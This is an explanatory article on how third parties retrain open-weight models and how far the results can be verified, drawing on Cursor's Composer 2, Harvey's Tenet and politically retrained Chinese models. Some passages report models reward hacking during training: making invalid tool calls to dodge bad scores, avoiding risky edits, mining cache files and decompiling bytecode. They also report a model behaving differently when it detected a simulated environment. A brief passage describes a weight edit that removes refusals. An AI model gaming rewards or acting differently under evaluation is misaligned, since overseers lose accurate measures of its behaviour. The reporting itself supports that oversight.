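# Open-weight model derivatives: how third parties retrain a base model and how far its behaviour can be verified

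## What is released with an open-weight model and what others make from it

In November 2026 Nous Research, an American AI laboratory, published Arete-27B, a further-trained version of Alibaba's language model Qwen3.8-27B. The aim, according to Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026), was to reinforce Western values in a Chinese model. Anyone can now download Arete-27B and retrain it.

Nous Research could do this because Qwen3.8-27B is an open-weight model. A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the input. Training sets the weights, and the "27B" in the name means that there are 27 billion of them. Many of the best-known commercial models stay on their developers' servers, where customers can only send text and receive text back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads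 them can run the model on their own machine, examine its internal activity and change the weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A model made by changing another model's weights is called a derivative, and the original is called the base model.

### The files in a release

Most open-weight models reach the public through Hugging Face, a website that hosts models in folders called repositories, much as GitHub hosts code. The weights make up most of a repository and are stored in one or several large files. At 16 bits per weight, a common precision for release, 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes. A small configuration file lists the network's dimensions, such as how many layers it has and how wide each one is, which software needs to arrange the weights correctly.

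A network takes in only numbers, so the release also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number. Models that hold conversations also come with a chat template, a short script that combines the instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one long string, with markers to show where each begins. Users rarely notice it. In the sample code for VECTORVV1's *Qwen3.6 27B OBI*, a model on Hugging Face, the tokenizer applies the template to a list of messages before anything reaches the model. A wrong template can make a good model look broken, and somebody who edits the template can put a standing instruction in front of every conversation without changing the weights.

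The licence sets out what others may do with the files. The model card is a page describing the model, with a few machine-readable fields at the top. On the card for *Qwopus3.6 27B v2*, these fields list Qwen3.6-27B as the base model, an Apache 2.0 licence, five languages and two training datasets whose names suggest that their text came from Anthropic's Claude models. The uploader supplied all of this information, and it may well be right, but the card provides no independent evidence for it.

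A release usually lacks the training data, the code that ran the training, and a record of the steps between the first version and the published one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the "data recipe" required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source. There are exceptions outside that group, such as the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that publishes its datasets and training code along with its models (TechTarget, *Ai2's new model more open than DeepSeek*, 2025). Without the data, an outsider cannot look up whether a given document was used in training, or repeat the training to see if it produces the same model. The weights also cannot be read the way a programmer reads source code.

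This gap carries over to derivatives. Nous Research published the training data for Arete-27B and the test it used, which is more than most makers do, but these document only the last step in making the model. They reveal nothing more about how Alibaba produced the 27 billion weights that Nous Research started from.

### Pretrained checkpoints and instruction-trained models

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they train it on a large amount of general text to predict what comes next. A copy saved at the end of this stage, called a pretrained checkpoint, does little except continue text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because exam questions in its training text often followed one another. The developer then trains the model on example conversations, and often on tasks with answers that software can grade. The resulting model follows instructions,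 declines some requests and has a recognisable style.

People in the field often use "base model" for the pretrained checkpoint alone, and even then the term is loose. Interconnects' *arcee ai goes all in on open models* praises the American company Arcee AI for releasing "true base models", which were trained without example conversations and saved before the final phase of pretraining, when developers reduce the size of each training step. The praise implies that some other checkpoints called "base" don't meet this standard. A wider sense, in which the base model is whatever released model the maker started from, is more useful for judging a derivative. Nous Research uses the word this way in its table of results, which labels the released Qwen3.8-27B "base" although that model already answered, refused and deflected questions like any finished chatbot.

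A maker can start from either a pretrained checkpoint or an instruction-trained model. A pretrained checkpoint has no trained refusals or house style to undo, though it will still have leanings from its pretraining text, and the maker has to supply all the conversational training. Starting from an instruction-trained model costs much less because it can already hold a conversation, but it also keeps everything else the developer trained in, including safeguards and stated views the maker may not want. Sometimes the developer releases only the instruction-trained version.

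### Kinds of derivative

The simplest kind of derivative is the full fine-tune. The maker continues training the base model on a smaller, chosen set of examples and lets every weight change. The new weight files have the same size and layout as the old ones but contain different numbers.

An adapter gets a similar effect with far fewer new numbers. For example, a weight matrix *W* with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns holds about 26 million numbers. The adapter's maker freezes *W* and trains two smaller matrices, *B* (5,120 by 16) and *A* (16 by 5,120), and the model then computes with *W + BA* in place of *W*. Together, *A* and *B* hold 163,840 numbers, about 0.6% as many as *W*. This method is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The maker can publish *A* and *B* for each matrix in one small file, but a user has to load the base model and apply the adapter to it.

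A user can also permanently add *BA* to *W*. LASR-Callum's instructions in *qwen3.6 27b lora 1000ex numina666 tulu334* show how to load Qwen3.6-27B, apply an adapter that LASR-Callum trained on about 530,000 tokens (word fragments), and merge it into the weights with one command. After the merge, there is no separate adapter to find, and the files look like those of a full fine-tune.

Merging combines two models with the same layout, usually derivatives of one base model, without any training. It combines their weights number by number, in the simplest case as a weighted average: *λ* times the first model's weight plus (1 − *λ*) times the second's. The result is a full set of weights that often has some of the skills of each original model.

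A direct weight edit also requires no training. The editor works out which weights to change and by how much, then edits them directly. One well-known edit starts from a direction *r* (a vector of length one) in the model's internal activity that appears when the model refuses a request. The editor replaces each matrix *W* that writes into that activity with *W − rrᵀW*, so that these matrices can no longer change the activity along *r*. The rest of the file stays the same.

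A quantised copy stores the same model in less space. Software replaces each weight with a small whole number and keeps a shared scale for each group of weights, so that multiplying the number by the scale gives roughly the original value. At 4 bits a weight, a 27-billion-weight model shrinks from 54 gigabytes to about 13.5, plus a little for the scales, which is small enough for a good home computer. Nearly every weight changes slightly. The copy usually behaves much like the original, but may not behave identically. Many quantised copies also come in another file format, such as GGUF, which is common on personal computers, or MLX, which is for Apple hardware. Converting the format alone can leave the weights unchanged.

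These operations can be applied to a model in sequence. For example, one person fine-tunes Qwen, another merges the result with a third person's model, and a fourth quantises the merge. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, links models to their parents in family trees and finds sprawling lineages that vary widely in size and structure.

### What a file hash proves

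A hash function computes a short string from a file of any length. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, written as 64 characters. Everyone who runs it on the same file gets the same string. Changing one bit of a 54-gigabyte file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. So if a tester publishes the hashes of the files she tested, and a company computes the same hashes from its own files, it has the same files.

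A model's hash contains no information about how the model behaves. Two copies that differ by one harmless bit have hashes as different as those of two unrelated models, so a mismatch does not show how much the models differ. A match does not show that a model is safe, because a faithful copy of a model with a hidden fault will also match the original's hash.

The result of a hash comparison also depends on which files are hashed. A GGUF file holds the tokenizer and usually the chat template along with the weights, so correcting the template changes the hash even if the weights stay the same. The ordinary Hugging Face layout keeps these in separate files, so the weight files can all match while the template differs. A careful tester therefore hashes the whole folder.

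### The host, the system prompt and the harness

Users reach an open-weight model through a host, the organisation or person that runs the model from its files. The host chooses which copy to run, perhaps a quantised one, and which settings to use. One setting is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is. Another, on many recent models, is whether the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

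In Nous Research's test, which scores factual answers on politically sensitive subjects from 0 to 5, such settings affected Arete-27B's average score much less than retraining did. With reasoning off, the model averaged 2.98 at temperature 0 and 2.88 at temperature 0.6. With reasoning on, at 0.6, it averaged 3.07, a provisional figure from two of five planned runs. Repeated runs differed by only about 0.03, so the settings did make a difference.

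The host also writes the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that users normally do not see. It can affect the model's output far more than the temperature does. In 2024 Nous Research released Hermes 3, a family of models derived from Meta's Llama 3.1 and designed to adopt whatever world view the system prompt sets out, according to The Decoder's *Nous Research's new Hermes 3 AI models promise high controllability*. Two hosts could use different system prompts with identical Hermes 3 files and give their users answers that express opposite political views.

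A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and permissions. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released one called Harness in August 2026. According to Global Times' *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, it lets a model find files in a code repository, change them, run tests and fix the errors. A user can ignore a bad command that a model writes in a chat window, but a harness with the necessary permissions runs it on the computer.

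### How many derivatives there are

Hugging Face reports on its own platform several times a year. It published its spring report on 17 March (Hugging Face, 2026). Constellation Research, an American analyst firm, quoted the summer report at length, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered the fall report in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Alibaba's own count appeared in Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*.

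| Date (2026) | Derivatives of Qwen | Whose count |
|---|---|---|
| March | over 113,000 (over 200,000 with every model that carries a Qwen tag) | Hugging Face |
| August | 151,448 | Hugging Face, in Constellation Research |
| August | over 300,000 | Alibaba, in Business Standard |
| 30 November | over 170,000 | Hugging Face, in 凤凰网 |

Alibaba's number is about twice Hugging Face's for the same month, which shows how much the total depends on what is counted. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* points out that Alibaba's total can include quantised copies and merges as well as models trained on new data. The summer report counted 82,506 derivatives of Google's models and found that Qwen had 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models combined. The third-largest source in that report was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-train builds of other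 developers' models. Many derivatives therefore come from a repackaged copy of Alibaba's files.

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tried to exclude repackaged models from their count of derivatives. They followed about 1,500 leading open models and counted a derivative only if its model card named one of these as the base model and it had more than five downloads. They left out re-uploads in formats such as GGUF and MLX. By this measure, 70% of the new derivatives in February 2026 had a Chinese base model, up from 10% in November 2023. Qwen models alone were the base for 69%. That figure may be somewhat inflated because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month; from May 2025 on, Lambert and Brand describe a slowly growing Qwen share of 40% or more. The method also depends on uploaders naming the base model honestly, and spam got through the filter in at least one month of 2024.

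Most of the open models with more than 100 billion weights that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tunes, quantised copies, format conversions or hardware adaptations of Chinese models, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as reported in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Chip makers account for part of this. AMD, for example, uploaded many converted versions of very large models but no original model of that size.

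Few of these repositories are widely used. According to the same summer report, 85.6% of all models on the platform had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model, because Hugging Face counts requests for files. An automated test that fetches a model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that fetches it once and serves a million customers adds one.

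### What someone judging a derivative has to find out

Suppose a hospital wants to run one of these models. Its technical staff have a folder of files and a card that a stranger wrote. They need to know whether the card names the true base model and what each person along the chain did to it. They also need to know how their exact copy behaves with the template, settings and harness that doctors will use. The card may not help with that; LASR-Callum's, for example, lists two evaluations as not yet done. The staff also need to know whether the model has hidden behaviour that ordinary questions would not reveal, such as behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. Once the model is running, perhaps on another company's servers, they need to know whether it is still the one they tested.

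## How a base model is retrained for a new product

A company that wants its own model usually starts with a base model built by another developer, and may continue pretraining it on text from its field. It then fine-tunes the model on examples, trains it by trial and error on tasks, and compresses it so that it costs less to run. Many makers skip some of these steps. Cursor, an American company that sells a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, took all of them to make Composer 2, a programming model launched in March 2026. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the work in unusual detail. The base was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, the launch announcement did not mention Kimi K2.5, but a user identified it within hours from the product's network traffic.

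### Choosing the base model

Starting from an existing model saves time. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, said that learning to pretrain a model first would have delayed a useful product for a very long time. But Cursor had no say in how Moonshot made the base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a successor built on the same Kimi K2.5 files and announces a much larger model that Cursor is training from scratch with SpaceXAI.

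Cursor compared Kimi K2.5 with two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. One test measured how well each model predicted Cursor's own private code. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and if the token that actually follows had probability *p*, the model's error on it is −log *p*. Perplexity is the exponential of the average error:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*)

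A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. Cursor used private code because a model can predict public code well by having memorised it.

DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest total error on this test, at 11.75 million against 13.81 million for Kimi K2.5 and 14.11 million for GLM-5. It also did best on a test in which the model has to reconstruct a file after a long series of edits. Kimi K2.5 led only on factual questions about programming, with 83.2% correct against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 because it was strong across the three tests and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. It is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through a few of many parallel blocks, so it needs as much memory as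 a very large model but much less computation.

Cursor deliberately ignored the base models' scores on benchmarks for completing tasks with tools, because later training changes those skills so much that the early scores predict little. A base model can still be too weak for reinforcement learning, because a model that never earns a reward on the training tasks has no successes to learn from. John Schulman explains this in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a series of experiments by Thinking Machines, an American AI laboratory. A maker who doesn't check whether the base model can earn rewards may discover the problem only after paying for the earlier steps.

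### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining trains the model to predict the next token, as in the original pretraining, on text that the maker chooses. Cursor did this in three phases. Most of the computing went into training on 32,000-token sequences of code and other text. A shorter phase used 256,000-token sequences so that the model could handle long files and sessions. The last phase was brief fine-tuning on selected coding tasks.

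According to Cassano, the model learns software libraries, common code patterns and some general knowledge from web pages at this stage. It learns to write code but not to tell correct code from incorrect code. The stage suits a maker with a lot of text that the base model was not trained on. A maker whose base model already covers the field can skip the stage and save the money. Outsiders cannot check what text was used for Composer. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed.

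To test whether continued pretraining helps the later stages, Cursor ran a smaller experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. It gave three copies of the model small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, followed by the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned more reward after it. Three copies of one small model are weak evidence for a model over thirty times the size, but the result is consistent with the idea that continued pretraining helps later training.

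During the real run, the error on Cursor's private code fell steadily, by about the same amount each time the amount of training doubled. If the error had levelled off or risen, Cursor would have known that something was wrong with the data or the settings. Error on code would not have shown the model getting worse at other subjects, such as French or medicine.

### Fine-tuning on examples

In fine-tuning on examples, also called supervised fine-tuning, the maker trains the model to predict good answers to a set of tasks. The examples can come from human experts, from a stronger model, or from the model's own best attempts. Experts are expensive. A stronger model can produce examples cheaply, but the model trained on them also picks up the stronger model's habits. The model's own attempts fit the way it already works, but training on them can only make it do more often what it already does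 sometimes.

Harvey, an American company that sells AI tools to law firms, trained GLM-5.2 to examine the documents in a company takeover, using the model's own attempts at the task. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes tasks with up to 80 million tokens of documents, far too many for one model to read at once. Harvey built a harness in which a lead model could delegate work to helper models. With the harness alone, GLM-5.2 met 46.1% of the grading criteria, because it delegated too little of the reading. After Harvey fine-tuned the model on transcripts of its attempts that covered the documents well, it met 60.1%.

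Too much fine-tuning on too few examples makes a model memorise them. The usual sign is an error that keeps falling on the training examples while rising on examples the maker held back.

### Training every weight or an adapter

The maker also has to choose which weights to train. Full fine-tuning changes all of them, while an adapter trains only the small matrices *B* and *A*. In practice the software also scales their product before adding it to *W*:

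*W′* = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*, and the constant *α* sets the strength of the correction. *B* starts as all zeros, so *W′* equals *W* when training begins. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, the maker trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

The saving in computation is smaller than this suggests. For a square matrix with *N* rows, full fine-tuning takes about 3*N*² multiplications per token: *N*² to compute the output, *N*² to pass the error back to earlier layers and *N*² to work out the change to *W*. An adapter avoids the last part but adds 6*Nr* for its own two matrices. In the example above, that comes to 67% of the multiplications needed for full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to repeating the Thinking Machines experiments, gives the same percentage. An adapter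 saves more memory than computation. Full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model, because the software stores several extra numbers for every weight it trains. Training an adapter needs only slightly more than running the model.

Makers would always choose the adapter if it worked as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines compared the two on Llama and Qwen models, using adapter ranks from 1 to 512 and tuning the step size separately for each rank (adapters need steps about ten times larger than full fine-tuning). On an instruction-following dataset and a reasoning dataset, high-rank adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. An adapter has limited capacity, and it learns more slowly once the data exceed that capacity.

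Adapters worked well when Thinking Machines attached them to all layers, especially the large feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. Many earlier experiments had attached them only to the attention layers, which relate the tokens to one another, where they did worse than adapters of about the same size on the feed-forward layers. Adapters also did worse when each update averaged over a large batch of examples, and a higher rank did not fix this.

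Later papers are less favourable to adapters. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that adapters trail full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples, with the same training procedure for both and 10 to 20 repeated runs per comparison. It also cites a 2024 study of Llama-2-7B by Biderman and colleagues, in which adapters of rank 256 closed the gap in instruction training but not in continued pretraining. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) proposes fully training the parts of the network that suit adapters badly and using adapters on the rest.

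Thinking Machines measured prediction error rather than task scores, which may explain part of the disagreement. Nobody in this literature disputes that adapters do worse than updating all the weights in continued pretraining on large amounts of text. For ordinary fine-tuning, the remaining gap is a point or two, which a maker with a small budget will often accept.

### Reinforcement learning in a copy of the product

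In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a program, a judge or a user scores the attempt. Cursor had the model attempt each programming task several times. Every attempt, with all its reading, editing and commands, received a reward *R*. The software then subtracted the group's average:

advantage of attempt *i* = *Rᵢ* − mean(*R*)

Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative one less likely.

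Many systems also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Cursor left this step out because dividing can make a small difference in reward count as much as a large one. If three of four attempts earn 1 and the fourth fails and earns 0, the advantages after division are 0.58 for each success and −1.73 for the failure. If all four succeed but the last loses 0.04 for an untidy comment, the advantages after division are the same. Harvey kept the division in its own training and had its judge score near-ties a second time to reduce the noise.

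Cursor ran the attempts in a copy of its own product. Each attempt had its own virtual machine with a full set of programming tools, connected to a duplicate of the servers behind the editor. A simpler setting would have been much cheaper, but the model could have learned to use tools that work differently in the product. Another reason for copying the product, Cassano told Sequoia Capital, was that the model could sometimes detect that it was in a simulated environment. It then tried tricks that had earned rewards there and behaved differently than it did with real users.

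A good reward is harder to build for work that software cannot check. No test shows whether a legal memo is sound, so Harvey had another language model grade each memo against an expert's list of criteria. Rewards can also come from users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turned users' reactions to the earlier Composer 1.5 into rewards and released a new version as often as every five hours. Users' dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% compared with the unimproved version.

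A small adapter can be enough when a model learns from one score per attempt, because each score carries very little information. Thinking Machines estimate that each attempt provides about one bit. In one of their experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which gives 320,000 bits at most. A rank-1 adapter for that model has 3 million numbers, more than enough to store that information, and rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in the experiments. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, also finds adapters "surprisingly competitive" in reinforcement learning and cites an earlier experiment on LLaMA-7B in which an adapter matched or slightly beat full training. The one-bit estimate assumes a single score at the end of each attempt. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added written hints at the point where an attempt had gone wrong, and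 such feedback presumably carries more than one bit.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Some argue that it mainly makes the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, the average score should rise while the score for the best of many attempts stays flat. Cursor saw both rise on tasks it had held back from training. This counts against the strict version of the argument, at least for a model that had just had extensive continued pretraining.

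### Rewards for manners, and habits that nobody wanted

A correct program can still come with a confusing explanation. Cursor therefore added rewards for coding style and clear communication, and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. It also charged the model for effort, with a penalty that rises quickly at first and then more slowly:

*C*(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

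Here *x* combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that the model used, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, raising *x* from 0 to 3 adds as much to the penalty as raising it from 8 to 15. Users notice extra minutes more when they ask for a one-line fix than when they hand over a large job.

Rewards like these can produce new problems. During training, Composer 2 began to write long chains of reasoning into its code comments, where users would have to read past them. It also sometimes ignored all its tools except the command line. Cursor watched for such habits and added rewards to discourage them when they appeared.

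A model can also learn to exploit flaws in the reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from training on real users. The training software originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The model also learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. The team noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

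The same thing happened in Composer 2.5, on artificial tasks such as rebuilding a deleted feature. In one case the model worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct the interface of another developer's software. Cursor found these cases with monitoring software that reads the attempts. It could not have found them from the scores, because an attempt that cheats successfully gets a high score. An outsider with only the finished weights cannot see the attempts.

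### Compressing the model and putting it into service

A maker can quantise a finished model, which takes little time and compute, but must then test whether the smaller copy behaves the same. Alternatively, the maker can train with low-precision numbers from the start, so that the model learns at the precision it will run at. Cursor took the second approach during reinforcement learning. The expert blocks, which hold most of the model's weights, used 4-bit numbers when computing outputs, and the update calculations used 8-bit numbers.

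Training with 4-bit numbers saves money but can be unstable. The ordinary 4-bit format shares one scale across a block of numbers from different tokens. When Cursor used it, training diverged, meaning that the updates made the model worse, so Cursor switched to a separate scale for each token. A faster but less exact way of dividing numbers also caused training to collapse after roughly a hundred steps. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert in training than in use. To prevent this, both Cursor and Harvey recorded which experts the running model had used and made the training software use the same ones.

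To make Composer 2 answer faster, Cursor trained extra layers that predict several tokens ahead. The main model then checks these predictions together, which takes less time than producing the tokens one by one. Cursor ran its tests on a fixed version of the real product so that the results would reflect what users get.

A maker who trained an adapter can merge it into the base model's weights, or keep it separate so that one server can hold many adapters for the same base model. Keeping adapters separate is cheaper for a company with many specialised models. It also means that the files on the server do not by themselves determine which model a given customer reaches.

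### What Cursor's training added

Cursor tested Composer 2 on CursorBench, its own benchmark of tasks taken from its engineers' work. It also used SWE-bench Multilingual, in which models fix public software written in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model and source of the score | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
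| Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | none | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 2, tested by Cursor | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Composer 2's gain over its base model is largest on Cursor's own test, at 25 points. Outsiders cannot repeat that test, and Composer 2 was trained in the same harness that the test uses. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain is either 8.6 or 0.7 points, depending on whose score for the base model is used. The training clearly made the model better at work inside Cursor, but how much it improved the model's programming in general is less clear.

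eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, according to Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president for developer education, only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base, Moonshot's Kimi. This is the company's own figure, given after users asked why the launch announcement did not mention Kimi. If it is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing for retraining as Moonshot had used for the base. For Composer 2.5, *Model Drop*, from the newsletter handyai (2026), puts Cursor's share at 85%. These shares don't measure how much of a model's behaviour comes from retraining. Cursor retrained Composer 2 almost entirely on programming, so most of what the model does outside programming may still come from the base.

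### Harvey's Tenet

Harvey introduced Tenet, a model for legal work, on 20 August 2026, according to Moonshot's Kimi website. Tenet started from Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model. Its training recipe is much shorter than Cursor's. Harvey describes only reinforcement learning, with a rank-64 adapter on all parts of the network, and no continued pretraining.

The training used about 1,750 task environments. In each one, the model received a short request like one a law firm partner might write, a folder of client documents, and tools for searching and drafting. A judge model then checked the result against an expert's list of about 50 criteria. The reward combined the share of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, and added a bonus for a perfect result. Training took about two months on roughly 150 Nvidia B300 chips, or about 220,000 chip-hours if they ran continuously.

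Tenet fully completed almost twice as many new tasks from LAB, Harvey's own benchmark, as Kimi K3 did, a gain of 9 percentage points. Fireworks, which provided the training system, puts Tenet's cost at $5.92 per task, compared with $5.62 for the base model. On a related set of 50 contract tasks, the gain was 2 points, or one task.

These scores depend heavily on how the tester runs the benchmark. Harvey's figures imply that Kimi K3 fully completes about one LAB task in ten. The Kimi website gives 26.7% for the same model, from a version of LAB that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran with its own harness and judge. On another legal benchmark, APEX Agents, Harvey's harness raised Kimi K3's score from a published 58.8% to 67.5% without any training. To find out what the retraining achieved, a buyer has to compare the base and the derivative with the same harness and judge.

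### What a product team leaves unmeasured

Cassano told Sequoia Capital, "We care about only one task," and Cursor's tests reflect that. In addition to running coding benchmarks, Cursor tested how Composer 2 handles instructions, interruptions and vague requests, whether it leaves code alone when the user only asked a question, and how good its code and comments are. These tests are sensible for a code editor, but the report includes no results for dangerous requests, contested political questions or behaviour that a particular phrase might trigger.

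Harvey's published tests are narrower still. Fireworks reports "minimal regression", but it measured this on tests of legal knowledge. One of the other benchmarks Harvey ran also covers finance, but none covers anything beyond law and finance. Harvey chose Kimi K2.6, another Moonshot model, to grade Tenet's training attempts because of its quality and efficiency. If Kimi K2.6 shares a blind spot with the base model, its grades provide no signal for correcting it. Either company may have run more tests, but customers cannot rely on unpublished results.

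There is some evidence that much of a base model survives this kind of training. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites two studies in which reinforcement learning changed a model's internal representations less than fine-tuning on examples did. Tenet still contains all of Moonshot's original weights under the adapter. But the amount of change in the weights doesn't reliably predict the change in behaviour. Removing a single direction from a model's internal activity can stop it from refusing requests, and ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken safeguards. So a customer can't assume that Tenet has either kept or lost Kimi's dispositions.

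This may rarely matter for a code editor, but a law firm could well ask Tenet about sanctions on a Chinese company or Hong Kong's national security law. The firm cannot tell from Harvey's published scores whether Tenet answers such questions as fully as it answers questions about a Delaware merger.

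## How a model's stated views are changed

Unlike Cursor and Harvey, some companies have retrained Chinese open-weight models specifically to change what the models say about contested political, historical or moral questions. These companies report large changes, but they are also the only source of the headline figures.

### Where a base model's views come from

Some of a model's views come from its pretraining text. If most of the text about a leader praises him, praise becomes the most likely continuation. Waight and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) tested this with Chinese state-coordinated media, meaning articles that the authorities script or tell newspapers to run. They continued pretraining separate copies of an open-weight model on scripted articles, other articles from state-controlled outlets, or ordinary web text, and graded the copies' answers at ten points over 1,000 training steps.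 Training on the state's articles made the answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable.

The effect probably reaches models made outside China too, since their developers also train on text from the Chinese web. A co-author's summary on the website solomonmg reports that every current model the team tested still gives more pro-government answers about Chinese leaders in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the less free the press, the more pro-government the answers in the local language compared with those in English (correlation −0.89). Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, so the correlation alone would be weak evidence that training text causes the difference. The training experiment strengthens the case, because its copies of the model differed only in the text they learned from.

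Developers add more views after pretraining, and Chinese developers have a legal reason to. A company that offers a chatbot in China must register it with the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. To pass, according to ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, the company has to fine-tune the model towards "core socialist values". It probably also runs a keyword filter for terms such as leaders' names. The filter runs on the company's servers, so anyone who downloads the model avoids it but still gets the fine-tuned answers, which are in the weights. *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025), from the media research group China Media Project, adds that Chinese benchmarks for AI models include questions about the Party's political red lines. Training a model to score well on these benchmarks therefore also trains it to give the approved answers.

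*Tokens of AI Bias* (China Media Project, 2026) concludes that Alibaba has trained Qwen3 models to give positive information about anything related to China, which goes beyond forbidding certain topics. China Media Project asked a Qwen model about China's international reputation and wrote the first line of the model's reasoning itself, a line about remembering its fine-tuning. The model continued with a numbered list of instructions for the answer. The list hints at how the model was trained but isn't a record of its training, because a forced opening can also lead the model to invent instructions.

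An ordinary question can bring out the same behaviour. Buntz (2026), in *We installed Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter qwen3.5-9b AI on a USB hard drive*, asked a local copy of Qwen whether Taiwan or mainland China produces better oolong tea. The model's reasoning began, "I need to recognize that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China." It then set out how to avoid the phrase "Taiwanese tea", and the answer placed the Taiwanese city of Taichung in "southern China". This is one question put to one small model, but a test limited to questions about Taiwan's status would have missed it.

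### R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1

Perplexity, an American AI search company, published the first well-known attempt to retrain such a model in February 2025. It named the model R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. The base was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights that gave official Party positions when asked about topics censored in China.

According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity listed about 300 censored topics and used them to build software that recognises censored answers in several languages. With this software, it collected 40,000 user prompts that had triggered such answers. It then had to find a good answer to each prompt, with reasoning, because DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it replies. Perplexity said this was one of the hardest parts and has not disclosed where the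 answers came from.

The model card for Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test using more than 1,000 multilingual examples. Human annotators and language models judged how likely each model was to evade a question or give a sanitised reply. The card presents the comparison as a chart and calls the new model "unbiased, accurate, and factual". An answer that doesn't evade the question can still be wrong or slanted, so a low rate of evasion supports only part of that description.

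Microsoft followed in April 2025 with MAI-DS-R1, trained from the same base. Its model card lists about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported biases, nearly nine times the number of prompts Perplexity collected. The card also lists 110,000 safety-training examples, so Microsoft was removing some refusals while adding others. In Microsoft's own test, the model responded to 99.3% of prompts on blocked topics, about the same as R1 1776.

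### Arete-27B

Nous Research's Arete-27B is better documented, because the laboratory published the training data and the test. The laboratory trained the model only by fine-tuning on examples, with no reinforcement learning. Razzaq (2026) gives the main numbers in *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B*. Nous Research assembled 34,878 prompts on seven topics, had another model, the teacher, answer them, and accepted 29,236 of the answers for training. An example averages about 900 tokens, including the prompt.

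Training then lowers the same −log *p* error that Cursor measured on its private code, added up over the tokens of the teacher's answer:

error = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁)

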